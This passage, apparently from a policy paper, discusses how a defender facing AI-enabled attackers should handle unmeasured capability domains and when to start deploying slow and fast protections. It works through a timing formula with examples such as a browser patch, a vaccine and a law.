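Leaving an unmeasured domain out of the profile in effect treats any lag there as tolerable. A cautious defender would instead assume that the lag exceeds the limit until there is evidence that it doesn't. Doing this for every unmeasured domain would take a lot of resources, so it makes sense only for those with a plausible route to a decisive attack.

Scores on different tests mostly rise together, so the defender can start from the domains it has measured. It could take the longest lag among them and add a few months. This estimate is only a guess, and the defender would have reason to raise it if loss fell sharply or a general index jumped, even if test scores in the domain itself had not changed.

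Some protections, such as cleaner indoor air or limits on long messages from strangers, don't depend on matching the attacker's AI. They are especially valuable here because the defender can rely on them without knowing its lag.

Deployment time also determines what the defender should do first. If an attacker might gain an ability at time $t_d$, the latest safe date to start deploying a protection is

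$$t_d + P_d - R_d$$

Suppose the earliest plausible date for a dangerous ability is 12 months away in every domain, and an attack would take one month to prepare. The defender can wait a year before starting on a browser patch that takes one month to deploy. It must start within two months on a vaccine that takes 11 months, if it knows which disease to prepare for. If a law takes 24 months, the defender should have started on it 11 months ago. The defender therefore can't wait for better measurements before starting on the slowest defences, though it often can for the fastest ones.
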